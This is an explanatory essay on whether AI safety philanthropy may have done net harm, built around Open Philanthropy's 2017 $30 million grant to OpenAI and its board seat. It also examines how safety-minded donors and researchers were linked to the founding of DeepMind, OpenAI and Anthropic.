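# Could AI Safety Philanthropy Do Net Harm, and Is That a Reason to Cap It?

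## What is the argument for capping AI safety funding?

AI safety is the research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing large-scale harm, whether through accidents, misuse or a loss of human control. Philanthropists have funded much of it since the mid-2010s. Their grants cover researchers' salaries, training for people new to the field, studies of how fast AI is advancing and proposals for regulating it. Some critics think part of this money backfired by raising AI capabilities (what the systems can do, as distinct from how safe they are) or by helping to create the frontier labs, the companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that build the most capable models. A donor who agrees might cap the share of their giving that goes to AI safety and give the rest to causes such as global health or animal welfare.

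Much of the dispute concerns one grantmaker. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, studies causes and recommends grants in fields including malaria, farm animal welfare and AI. Its largest source of funds is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. People often loosely say that Open Philanthropy "funded" the grants it recommended. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion site for people who try to do the most good with their time and money), one participant wrote that Open Philanthropy had given far more to global health than to AI. Another replied that "recommended" was the accurate verb, since Open Philanthropy itself had not directly given any money away.

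### Three terms

Suppose a foundation pays a team to make chatbots follow instructions more reliably. The improved chatbots may be safer, but they may also sell better, and the revenue may fund a larger and more dangerous successor. The foundation could be confident that its grant will have a big effect and still not know whether the grant is net negative, meaning that it does more harm than good overall. This kind of doubt is called sign uncertainty. A donor to a malaria charity is usually unsure only how much good the gift will do, such as whether it will save five lives or fifty.

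Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the action. If a foundation puts $10 million into an AI start-up, and ordinary investors would have supplied the same sum on the same terms a month later, the foundation changed very little, however well or badly the company later behaves. This makes it harder to blame the foundation for the company's harms or to credit it with any good.

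Expected value is the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. A grant with a 60% chance of doing 100 units of good and a 40% chance of doing 80 units of harm has an expected value of 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 80 = +28, so it helps on average despite a large chance of harm. If the harm were 200 units instead, the expected value would be 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20, although the grant would still probably do good. Knowing that a grant will probably help is therefore not enough to decide whether to make it.

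### Worldview diversification

Open Philanthropy already had a policy of splitting its budget across causes, for reasons that had little to do with sign uncertainty. Holden Karnofsky, its co-founder and former chief executive, set them out in *Worldview Diversification* (2016). He uses "worldview" to mean a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours one kind of giving. These beliefs concern facts, morality and how to reason when both are in doubt. Worldview diversification means putting significant, though not necessarily equal, resources behind each worldview that the funder finds highly plausible.

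Karnofsky's main illustration compares people and chickens. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, estimated that its top charity could save a year of human life for about $100. Open Philanthropy estimated that campaigns aimed at food companies could spare over 200 hens from cages per dollar. If each hen gains two years of life that is 25% better, a dollar buys the equivalent of about 100 hen-years. Someone who values a hen-year as highly as a human year should then rate the campaigns 10,000 times as cost-effective as the charity, while someone who thinks chickens do not suffer in any way that matters should rate them at zero. Very few positions in between make the two causes roughly equally cost-effective.

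Karnofsky thinks a philanthropic funder should split its budget among worldviews when it is deeply unsure which one is best and each cause shows strongly diminishing returns. He takes seriously the alternative of giving everything to the likeliest worldview, or to the one with the highest stakes, because a philanthropist has less reason than an investor to avoid risk. Investors diversify because going broke is especially bad, but a philanthropist who fails to do any good suffers nothing comparable. Open Philanthropy therefore aimed to be risk neutral, maximising expected value and accepting a high chance of failure, so the case for splitting the budget has to show that doing so raises expected value.

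When returns diminish, splitting a budget evenly across worldviews can do more good than spending it all on the best one. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and one-tenth of the budget would do X units of good under any of nine of them and 5X under the last. Suppose also that ten times the money accomplishes only twice as much, which was Karnofsky's rough guess for causes like farm animal welfare and AI risk. Spending the whole budget on the best worldview then yields 2 × 5X = 10X, while splitting it evenly yields 5X + 9X = 14X. Karnofsky concedes that the result fails if one worldview's opportunities are orders of magnitude better.

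Karnofsky also argues for splitting money among causes by imagining people with different values who must agree on how to use a fortune before they know which of them will get it. They would plausibly agree that whoever gets it should share it among everyone's causes up to the point of diminishing returns. If ten times the money does only twice as much good, a rich person who keeps a tenth for their own cause loses half of what they could have done for it, while the others gain enormously. He adds that a funder working in many causes has trained staff on hand if it changes its mind, is useful to donors with other values, and gets a fairer test of its own judgement, since with ten long shots it can reasonably hope that one will succeed. He thinks the practice suits large funders but makes no sense for an individual giving $100 or even $100,000 a year.

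Good Ventures' *Worldview Diversification* is a shorter version of the same essay, written on behalf of both organisations as partners. In January 2018 Raemon, in *OpenPhil's "Update on Cause Prioritization / Worldview Diversification"*, linked to a follow-up in which Open Philanthropy discussed how to divide capital among worldviews. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification*, the grantmaker's current statement of the policy, lists four worldviews: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and a view that extends moral concern to animals. Grants to prevent an AI catastrophe fit most naturally under global catastrophic risk. The emphasis has changed since 2016, and Coefficient Giving now thinks the most compelling reason to split its funding is that the worldviews may have no common scale. It therefore generally allocates money by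 how credible it finds each worldview overall, and accepts that this will not maximise impact by any single standard.

This policy limits what AI safety can receive, but neither its 2016 version nor its current one rests on the possibility that AI safety grants make the world worse. Critics of AI safety funding would need a cap on its share for reasons other than a shortage of good grants. Karnofsky's 2016 limit came largely from such a shortage, because he thought tens of millions of dollars a year could likely fund the best work on AI risk and much more would achieve little. The bad outcome he discussed was money that achieves nothing. Coefficient Giving's current limit comes from doubt about values and methods, and the organization writes that philanthropists should aim for maximum expected impact and "not simply hedge our bets".

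### The argument, step by step

The argument for a cap adds the possibility of harm. Set out in full, it runs:

1. Some money meant for AI safety sped AI up or helped to build frontier labs.
2. Future grants may do the same.
3. Donors cannot reliably tell in advance which grants will.
4. Giving to other causes protects a donor against this.
5. So a donor should cap AI safety's share of their giving.

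People often conflate the claims that past funding did harm, that the next dollar might do harm, and that a cap is the right response. Each can be true without the others. Step 1 does not establish the first claim, because a grant that sped up AI may also have produced safety benefits that outweigh the harm. Even if Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI, the case critics cite most, was a bad mistake, that would be weak evidence against a grant to a university group today. Similarly, a clean record would give little assurance about a new kind of grant.

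The claim about the next dollar (steps 2 and 3) does not by itself justify a partial cap. A donor who thinks the next AI safety grant has negative expected value should give nothing to such grants, while one who thinks it has positive expected value, and better value than the alternatives, has no obvious reason to stop at 20% of their budget while good grants remain. The argument needs an extra premise, such as a special aversion to doing harm or a real offsetting effect from the other causes. Step 4 is supposed to supply this premise, but "protects" could mean either that the other causes do well when AI grants do badly or only that their results are not closely linked to those of AI grants.

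### Who accepts which steps

An exchange from 2023 shows how people who agree on the early steps of the argument can disagree about later ones. The Long-Term Future Fund makes grants to reduce global catastrophic risks, especially those from advanced AI and pandemics. It was short of money that summer, and one of its managers, Linch (2023), published an appeal. By 13 September the fund had raised about $1.1 million, and matching money from Open Philanthropy brought the total to about $3.3 million.

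One reader of the appeal wrote that they would have wired $300,000 to $400,000 that day, had they not worried that AI safety was really a front for advancing AI capabilities. The gift would have equalled roughly a third of what the fund raised before matching. The reader found the theory "at least kind of true", thought it would be quixotic to work out exactly how true, and pointed to the ties between people in the appeal and "dangerous organizations such as Anthropic". They therefore accepted that past money did harm, that the next dollar might, and in effect that an outsider could not tell whether it would. They decided to give the fund nothing, and did not mention a cap or moving the money to another cause.

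In reply, the manager conceded most of this. They wrote that it would be untrue to call a donation to the fund definitely net positive. They doubted that anyone trying to improve the long-term future could find actions with much more than a 60% or 70% chance of doing so, and said the most obvious way for a grant to go wrong was to advance AI capabilities more than safety. They also thought the fund's wider community was very likely responsible for some of the worst boosts to capabilities of the previous decade, and admitted that the fund had not tracked its own harmful grants well.

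The manager still thought the fund should carry on, and compared its grants to a series of slightly favourable coin flips. If a funder makes 100 independent grants, each with a 60% chance of scoring +1 and a 40% chance of scoring −1, the total is positive about 97% of the time. The manager then listed ways the real odds could be worse. One terrible grant could wipe out the gains from all the others. The grants also share assumptions, so a single mistake could make nearly all of them harmful. In the extreme case where they all succeed or fail together, the chance of a positive total drops to 60%. A funder also may not get to make many grants that matter. The manager guessed that the correlation between grants is high but not very close to complete, and warned readers not to trust the exact probabilities.

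This manager sympathized with people who gave up on AI and turned to reducing suffering, most likely through farmed animal welfare, but thought they were mistaken. The manager considered past harm a reason to be much more careful, but a poor reason to stop. In effect, the manager accepted steps 1 to 3 and rejected the conclusion.

A second manager at the fund disputed the scope of step 1. The manager argued that most of the capability gains by people working in the name of AI safety came from people who were trying to raise capabilities, with some early work on training chatbots from human feedback as the main exception. If so, the record is stronger evidence against backing labs than against funding safety research. The manager also suspected that a shortage of grants was pushing researchers towards jobs at Anthropic. If that is true, the would-be donor's refusal, too, could have done either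 net good or net harm.

The first manager agreed, but only for a fund with as little money as theirs had then. With more money, the fund would lower its bar and pay more newcomers to build their skills, and those grants would carry a greater risk of advancing capabilities. This is the closest anyone in the exchange came to giving a reason for a cap, since it implies that the risk grows with the budget. The manager did not use it to argue for a cap, and still considered the extra grants cost-effective.

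Elsewhere, people have defended individual steps. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* (Schmied, 2026) supports step 2 by listing the downside risks. Karnofsky puts the odds that AI safety work does good at barely better than even, which is close to step 3. Karnofsky has since joined Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. In a longer extract in *Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk*, Karnofsky suggests that anyone who wants a smaller but robustly positive impact should perhaps work on farm animal welfare or global poverty. This comes near step 4, but it is advice about choosing a cause, and in the same passage Karnofsky calls AI safety a great one to work in.

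St Jules (2020) makes the general case for step 4 in *Hedging against deep and moral uncertainty*, arguing that a donor can sometimes assemble a portfolio that looks good under every worldview they find plausible, even if each part of it might be harmful under one of them. One contributor to the discussion *Diversify Your Moral Risk Portfolio* argues that trying to make sure of doing some good is irrational, and that a donor should maximise expected good instead. The same contributor doubts that anyone will ever be able to tell whether a portfolio is net positive.

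No prominent critic or funder appears to have stated step 5 outright. The closest cases are two users of the Effective Altruism Forum. One wants the movement to shift its emphasis from the long-term future back to less uncertain work on poverty, animals and arguably climate change, but the summary of that critique gives no maximum for AI. The other builds AI safety tools for a living and gives their own money to GiveWell's charities, citing humility, moral uncertainty and the value of a balanced set of priorities. Those reasons for a personal choice don't depend on AI safety money doing harm.

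## What did the 2017 grant to OpenAI buy?

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a nonprofit research group little more than a year old. The grant could have mattered because of the money, the public endorsement that came with it, or the OpenAI board seat that Open Philanthropy received. Much of the disagreement comes from people who judge the grant by only one of these effects.

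### The terms

Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) sets out the terms of the grant. OpenAI would get $10 million a year for three years, to spend on any of its work. Open Philanthropy would get no equity, but Karnofsky, its executive director at the time, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee the lab's work on safety and governance. Good Ventures published a short notice with the same terms.

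Open Philanthropy thought general support for OpenAI would probably do some good by itself, but it wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership". It wanted to get close to an industry group that was trying to build transformative AI (roughly, AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did), was advancing the state of the art and employed top researchers. Only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly met all three criteria, though a company called Vicarious possibly did too. Open Philanthropy hoped that a partnership with such a lab would give safety researchers a good place to work, make their field more respectable and help shape policy discussions if transformative AI seemed near.

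Open Philanthropy expected the size of the grant to surprise readers, and gave several reasons for it. It thought that if transformative AI arrived within about 20 years, OpenAI was fairly likely to have far more influence over events than groups that worked only on reducing risk. It also distrusted plans that reached more than ten years ahead, and thought a working relationship with a leading lab would be useful in more futures than any single line of research. Because OpenAI had other sources of money, Open Philanthropy was comfortable with the share of OpenAI's funding it would provide.

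Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week. He expected to argue for research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend), intensive study of future policy problems and high-quality basic research. The basic research is hard to count as a safety benefit, since Open Philanthropy described most of OpenAI's work as advancing the state of the art.

OpenAI approached Open Philanthropy first, asking about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing general support and a partnership. A grant restricted to safety work was therefore a realistic alternative, though it might still have freed up other money for capabilities.

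Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisors and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy had relied largely on its technical advisors, at least two of whom worked at OpenAI, when it picked out OpenAI and DeepMind as the two labs that mattered. These ties don't show that the decision to fund OpenAI was wrong.

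Open Philanthropy also promised to review the grant informally each year and in more depth at the end of the three years. It would ask whether the partnership had concretely changed what OpenAI did, and whether OpenAI looked like "a significant positive force for reducing potential risks". Staff may have done these reviews privately, but Open Philanthropy appears never to have published any. The grant's page still had none in July 2025, more than five years after the term ended.

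### How much the money mattered

How much the grant bought depends heavily on what the $30 million is compared with. OpenAI's backers had pledged $1 billion in 2015, which would make the grant 3% of the total, but most of that money never came. OpenAI (2024) wrote that the nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from Elon Musk, one of its founders, and more than $90 million from everyone else, or roughly $135 million in total.

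Musk later sued OpenAI over its turn to profit, and a jury sided with OpenAI in 2026 (KTVU, *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*). The testimony fits OpenAI's figures. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, put total donations below $150 million (*Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake*). Musk said he gave roughly $38 million in donations and rent (Bloomberg, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*). By Brockman's figure, Good Ventures supplied more than a fifth of all donations to OpenAI.

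One $10 million instalment would have covered nearly a third of OpenAI's spending in 2017. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing that year, about a quarter of its expenses, which implies a total of about $32 million. Its 2018 tax filing, as reproduced by Civic Intelligence, lists total revenue of just under $50 million, so an instalment would have been about a fifth of that year's revenue.

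The grant's share shrinks again once investors arrive. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and, according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*, a total of $13 billion from 2019 to 2023. The shares below assume that Good Ventures paid the full grant in three equal instalments.

| Compared with | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments announced in 2015 | $1 billion | 3% |
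| All donations to the nonprofit | about $135 million | about 22% |
| Donations from everyone except Musk | over $90 million | up to 33% |
| OpenAI's spending in 2017 (one instalment) | about $32 million | about 32% |
| OpenAI's revenue in 2018 (one instalment) | $50 million | 20% |
| Microsoft's 2019 investment | $1 billion | 3% |
| Microsoft's investments, 2019–2023 | $13 billion | 0.2% |

The grant was large compared with the money OpenAI actually had, which is the right comparison for its research between 2017 and 2019. It also came at a difficult time. Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified that the lab ran "on a shoestring" with very little cash in hand. In 2018, OpenAI hoped to raise $100 million and got about half, according to *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017* (2026), which lists Good Ventures among the major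 donors.

A grant can supply a large share of a budget and still have little counterfactual impact. Moskovitz, whose fortune funds Good Ventures, reviewed messages from the time and discussed the question with Karnofsky. He concluded that without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner, so it would have created its for-profit arm and raised its next round before 2019. Alternatively, he thought, the other early funders might have given more. He put the chance that OpenAI would never have started at effectively zero, and he hoped that "we actually slowed acceleration by participating".

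His critics in that discussion replied that most of them were imagining a poorer OpenAI, which had to accept worse terms from investors and so moved more slowly, rather than a world without OpenAI. One compared its research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has perhaps a 1% chance of producing a very impressive model. On those invented numbers, the grant's 30 draws alone give a 26% chance of at least one success. They raise the chance from 65% to 74% if the rest of OpenAI's donations paid for another 105 draws. They change it very little if there were 970 other draws, as there could have been had backers given the full $1 billion they pledged.

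The answer to the urn argument was that investors pay for smaller milestones along the way, so OpenAI would have needed to find only another $30 million, which in theory could have come from its founders' commitments. The trial evidence weakens the point about commitments, since most of the founders' money never arrived. But it also includes an example of a backer stepping in when Musk withheld funds in late 2017. Reid Hoffman, the founder of LinkedIn, covered salaries and operations, according to the OpenAI post quoted by TipRanks.

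OpenAI's plans also required more money than charity could provide, so no plausible grant could have kept it away from investors for long. According to its own timeline, OpenAI realized in early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars for computing. That July, its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, guessed that human-level AI would take less than $10 billion of hardware. The whole $30 million would have covered about eleven months of spending at the 2017 rate, and less as costs rose.

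The cash probably changed OpenAI's schedule by some months at most, and the direction is unclear. It sped OpenAI up by letting it do more research before 2019, but it may also have slowed OpenAI down by letting it put off raising commercial money. Moskovitz's hope that the second effect was larger may be right, but no public evidence supports it.

### The endorsement

When Open Philanthropy announced the grant, some people thought it had bought a board seat cheaply, at 3% of OpenAI's expected endowment. Ben Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, saw the low price as a warning sign. He argued that if the money meant little to OpenAI, it must have been getting something else, which he thought was Open Philanthropy's visible backing for OpenAI as a safety project. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

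One reader objected that OpenAI had been pledged $1 billion but did not yet have it, so $30 million might be a significant sum for it. Hoffman answered that in that case Open Philanthropy was substantially enlarging an organization that he thought made AI more dangerous. Figures that came out later support the reader's point. They undercut Hoffman's first argument, which relied on the price being low, and leave him with the second, which depends on how much the money sped OpenAI up. Neither argument shows that the grant's harm exceeded whatever good Karnofsky could do on the board.

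Another commenter doubted that OpenAI needed anyone's endorsement, since it had famous founders and could hire whom it liked. A third said they had never heard anyone infer from Open Philanthropy's involvement that OpenAI took safety seriously. Hoffman worried less about people who already followed the subject than about newcomers a year later. These newcomers would see Open Philanthropy funding OpenAI alongside the established safety groups, hear no public objections and assume that the experts agreed.

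His longer essay, *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, describes two ways OpenAI could do harm. If its research led towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), OpenAI would become a credible rival to DeepMind. That would make a race more likely, and each lab would be tempted to skip safety checks to stay ahead. If the research did not come close to superintelligence, which he then thought more likely, OpenAI would draw money, talent and attention away from the groups working directly on alignment. He gave Karnofsky's time as an example.

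Several readers disputed the idea of a race between two labs, since Google Brain, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu already had large research groups. One argued that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, had done far more to bring Asian governments into the field. AI's later development has made Hoffman's race scenario look more relevant than his diversion scenario. But Hoffman mainly objected to OpenAI's existence, and OpenAI had existed for more than a year when the grant came, so the grant can be blamed only for what its endorsement added.

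That addition might have come through recruitment. A later critic, judging from conferences and job boards, thought the relationship had led safety-minded people to take jobs at OpenAI. One of the grant's strongest defenders partly agreed, saying that the work these people did there probably mattered far more than the $30 million, but that the grant was not the reason most of them joined. Amodei and Christiano were already on OpenAI's staff. Nobody seems to have counted the people who joined because of the grant, so any estimate of this effect is a guess.

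A related theory is that OpenAI traded the board seat for silence, since Open Philanthropy's friends might otherwise have denounced the lab. Hoffman's essay gives some reason to doubt this. He complained that few people in the field had publicly criticized OpenAI's original plan, even though none of the many he had talked to would defend it as their own view. He wrote this within weeks of the grant's announcement, so the grant can't explain much of the silence up to then, though it could have prolonged it.

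### The board seat

Open Philanthropy had based its case for the grant on the partnership, so the main benefit should have come through the board seat. *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, which Loeber pieced together from tax filings and archived web pages, lists Karnofsky as one of six directors at the end of 2017 and one of eight at the end of 2020. He was a director in 2019, when OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary and took Microsoft's first investment. Either he supported those steps or his vote was not enough to stop them.

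There is little evidence of what Karnofsky achieved. Moskovitz wrote that Karnofsky was "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and encouraging OpenAI's other leaders to spend time on them. He added that it is hard to show what any one director changes, and that he was unsure what could legally be made public. Another person recalled a colleague of Karnofsky's saying that the seat had led to improvements she couldn't describe because of confidentiality agreements. These accounts may be accurate, but they come from the funder's side and outsiders cannot check them.

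Open Philanthropy's claim to the seat also lasted only for the three years of the grant, according to a comment on Loeber's timeline. The comment's author later reported that Open Philanthropy had confirmed this. From 2020 on, Karnofsky was a director because OpenAI's board kept him. OpenAI (2021) announced in September 2021 that Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, was joining the board. Karnofsky left that autumn, citing a potential conflict of interest because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, was helping to start Anthropic, a rival lab.

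Toner had once worked at Open Philanthropy, and Loeber inferred that Karnofsky had picked her to take over his seat. Karnofsky may have recommended her. But if the agreement had expired, he could not have appointed her himself, and she did not hold the seat on Open Philanthropy's behalf.

Three directors left during the first seven months of 2023, and the rest could not agree on replacements. On 17 November, four of the remaining six, Toner, Sutskever, Tasha McCauley (a technology entrepreneur) and Adam D'Angelo (the head of Quora), dismissed Altman. If a supporter of Altman had held Toner's seat, the vote could have been tied three to three. Loeber thought the dismissal would also have been less likely if even one of the three departed directors had stayed. So if the grant contributed to the dismissal, it did so through a long chain of events in which Karnofsky recommended Toner, the board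 accepted her, several colleagues happened to leave and Sutskever, an OpenAI founder, turned against Altman.

Toner (2023) wrote that the decision to dismiss Altman was about "the board's ability to effectively supervise the company", and that the directors had not been trying to slow OpenAI down. Her account conflicts with the view that the safety camp was finally using its power. The law firm WilmerHale later investigated and found a breakdown of trust between Altman and the board, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's board allegedly learned about ChatGPT launch on Twitter*. It was Toner who alleged that the board learned of the launch that way. If she was right, a director might not hear about the company's most important product before the public did, which suggests that a board seat was worth much less than it looked.

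Before this attempt to remove Altman, the researchers who went on to found Anthropic had asked the board to push him out and failed, according to three people familiar with the matter cited in a news report that Willison quotes in *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding*.

The 2023 attempt to remove Altman failed within a week. He returned after a staff revolt, and Fortune (2024) reported that people with technology and business backgrounds replaced the mostly technical and academic directors who had ousted him. Sutskever also lost his board seat. In May 2024, he and Jan Leike left the company. They had led its "Superalignment" team, which worked on keeping very advanced AI safe.

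Some of the grant's defenders had cited that team as a benefit of the grant, because OpenAI had promised it a fifth of the company's computing power over four years. The promise was smaller than it sounded, because it referred to the computing power OpenAI had in 2023. If that grew about fourfold a year, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be less than a thousandth of the total by 2027. The team's link to the grant is also weak, since Karnofsky had left the board almost two years before OpenAI announced the team.

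The nonprofit kept formal control through all this. OpenAI planned to sideline its nonprofit board, but the attorneys general of two states blocked the plan. In 2025 the for-profit subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose as well as profit, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation's 26% stake was worth roughly $130 billion on paper, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. The Chronicle also quoted a critic who wondered whether the foundation was "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". The 2017 grant bought no equity, so it gives Good Ventures no claim on this stake.

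Olson (2026), in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, notes that a nonprofit board still controls the company, but that its new members press harder for returns to investors and are very unlikely to dismiss Altman again. Only the legal structure survived, and OpenAI would have had it without Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's right to the influence it paid for had lapsed by 2020, and the last plausible trace of that influence on the board disappeared when Toner resigned in November 2023.

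### Was it a reasonable bet?

After Altman's return, the critic who raised the recruitment point argued more broadly that companies rarely turn down huge profits and power, so a funder should have expected OpenAI to put capabilities ahead of safety once that became profitable. In the critic's view, the board seat failed when it was tested, and in the meantime Open Philanthropy's name helped OpenAI look careful. The same $30 million could have funded an organization the size of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small alignment research group, for about ten years at its 2017 budget or about four at its 2020 budget. The critic thought all this was so foreseeable that people should trust the grantmakers' judgement less on other questions too.

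The replies mostly disputed the claim that the grant's failure was foreseeable. One pointed out that, just after Altman's dismissal, prediction markets gave him a real chance of staying out. If he had, nobody would now call the board seat useless, so the critic was judging the bet by how one close contest ended. This is a good objection to the charge of obvious incompetence, but it does less to show that the bet was a good one, because Open Philanthropy paid for three years of influence over a lab it expected to matter for twenty.

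Another reply was that a board seat at the lab that would go on to lead the field was well worth $30 million, and that the mistake was making so little effort to keep it. Altman's role complicates this view, because he had invited Open Philanthropy in, had helped design a board that could fire him, and, by Moskovitz's account, would have been content if Open Philanthropy had declined. It therefore had little to bargain with after the grant ended, and perhaps not much before.

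In *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, an interview from before Altman's dismissal, Patel asked Karnofsky about the risk that his grants do harm. Karnofsky said that Open Philanthropy works hard to understand the downsides of a large grant, then goes ahead if the benefits still look greater, and that its aim is "not to avoid harm at all costs". He agreed that faster progress in AI is bad, other things being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. But he did not accept that OpenAI was a negative force. He said it had set some useful precedents, and he guessed that the company that would have taken its place would have cared less about the risks.

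He also argued that even if OpenAI had done net harm, the grant should be judged separately, because much of its purpose was to let Open Philanthropy take part in the lab's early decisions. He said this had brought benefits. The published transcript garbles his overall verdict, but he seems to have meant that the grant was one of Open Philanthropy's better ones.

The strongest part of this defence is that it separates the grant from the lab. Critics who go straight from "OpenAI is dangerous" to "the grant was harmful" have no reply to this. The comparison with a less careful substitute is weaker. It defends OpenAI's existence, which the grant did not bring about, and would excuse almost any support for a lab whose leaders talk about safety. The defence of the grant therefore depends on what Karnofsky accomplished as a director. Open Philanthropy's first question for its own reviews was whether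 the partnership had made concrete differences to what OpenAI did, but neither Karnofsky in the interview nor Moskovitz in his comments named a decision that OpenAI would have made differently without the partnership.

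## Did safety-minded donors help create the frontier labs?

The 2017 grant came too late to have created OpenAI, but some critics make the broader claim that people worried about AI brought about the frontier labs. In a 2021 interview, Alexander Berger, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, relayed a version of this claim from the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen. Nielsen thought one of the biggest effects of effective altruists' concern about AI was to cause the creation of DeepMind and OpenAI and to speed AI up. Berger did not vouch for this or call the result clearly bad, but he thought effective altruists had hardly grappled with the possibility.

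Effective altruism barely existed when DeepMind started in 2010. The people involved belonged to a looser circle of researchers, writers and rich enthusiasts who expected machines to surpass humans and feared what would follow. Remmelt (2023), in *What did AI Safety’s specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?*, gathered links between that circle and the labs. A cap on AI safety grants would limit only charitable money, so it matters which kind of link helped create the labs.

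| Lab | Charitable money | Private investment | Introductions, staff and ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind (2010) | Donations to the charity behind the Singularity Summit | Peter Thiel, Jaan Tallinn, Elon Musk | The summit led the founders to Thiel |
| OpenAI (2015) | Gifts from Musk and others, then the 2017 grant | None until 2019 | Musk's fear of AI; safety researchers on the staff |
| Anthropic (2021) | None known at the founding | Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt, later FTX | Founders, methods and motive came from OpenAI |

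### DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. The Singularity Summit gave Hassabis and Legg the chance to pitch to Peter Thiel, who became their biggest early investor. The charity that ran the summit, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was already warning that such AI might destroy humanity. By one account, its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced them to Thiel. Elon Musk also invested early, as did Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who has since become one of the largest donors to AI safety. Tallinn's stake was about 1%.

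Charitable money therefore helped DeepMind only indirectly, by supporting an event that put its founders in touch with a wealthy investor. That may still have mattered a good deal. Few investors in 2010 would have backed a start-up with no product and a plan to build AGI, so one early investment could have decided whether the founders began that year or had to wait.

Without its early investors, DeepMind seems more likely to have started later than never to have started. Hassabis and Legg had settled on their goal before they pitched to Thiel, and within a few years large technology companies were competing hard for researchers like theirs. After Google bought DeepMind in 2014, Google funded the research, and the early investors no longer had shares to vote.

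### OpenAI's founding

DeepMind's sale helped prompt the founding of OpenAI. Musk and Sam Altman worried about Google controlling the most advanced AI, and in December 2015 they and several researchers started OpenAI as a nonprofit counterweight. Remmelt links the founding to a conference that Musk attended earlier that year, held by the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with AI risk. The timing is weak evidence that the conference led to OpenAI, because Musk had already invested in DeepMind and knew that someone might build AGI. Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025) lists a $1 million gift from Moskovitz and Cari Tuna to the institute, but there is no sign that the gift paid for the conference.

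Musk's own fear of AI is a more likely cause. Without it, he would have had much less reason to give tens of millions of dollars to a research group that sold nothing. Of the three labs, only OpenAI began on charitable money, and some of that money was given out of fear of AI. But the founding donors were funding an effort to build advanced AI, which they hoped OpenAI would do more safely than Google. Donors who funded only alignment research or policy work contributed nothing to that effort.

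Not everyone who had warned about AI welcomed OpenAI. Yudkowsky later wrote that its launch had "trashed humanity's chances of survival", and that this harm outweighed anything else the people involved had done with their lives. Critics who blame "the AI safety community" for OpenAI are grouping OpenAI's founders with some of its fiercest opponents.

Staff probably sped OpenAI up more than donations did. In the discussion under Remmelt's list, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, guessed that people who worked at OpenAI for altruistic reasons had brought advanced AI forward by between six months and three years. He gave no method, so this is one informed person's impression, and he noted that it was higher than the estimates of others he had talked to. He also thought their presence was probably good on balance because it led to influence and safety research, though he did not count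 their capabilities work as good in itself. Even six months is as much as the cash from the 2017 grant could plausibly have sped up advanced AI.

### Anthropic's founders and their ties to funders

Dario Amodei, who became a vice-president of research at OpenAI, and his sister Daniela were among the staff who cared about safety. They left with several colleagues in late 2020. Mathews and Goldman (2025) write in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* that the group left partly because they thought OpenAI under Altman was putting commercial products ahead of safety research. The journalist Karen Hao is less flattering in her book about OpenAI, writing that the group also distrusted Altman personally and wanted to control AI development according to its own values. They hurried because each generation of models cost more to train than the last, so a new competitor would soon be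 unable to catch up.

Two of Anthropic's founders were interested in philanthropy before they started the company. Jared Kaplan, now its chief science officer, recalls that he and Dario Amodei spent a car journey as doctoral students discussing which charitable causes could do the most good (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*).

Tallinn and Moskovitz were among Anthropic's first investors, along with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, who also backed work on AI risk, later bought $500 million of non-voting shares. According to Tallinn, Anthropic was well under way by then. Personal ties between Anthropic's founders and Open Philanthropy predate the company.

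| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2017 | Holden Karnofsky, engaged to Daniela Amodei and sharing a house with her brother, joins OpenAI's board |
| Late 2020 | The Amodeis and colleagues leave OpenAI |
| 2021 | They found Anthropic; Tallinn and Moskovitz invest; Karnofsky, by now Daniela Amodei's husband, leaves OpenAI's board |
| 2024 | FTX's stake sells for $884 million |
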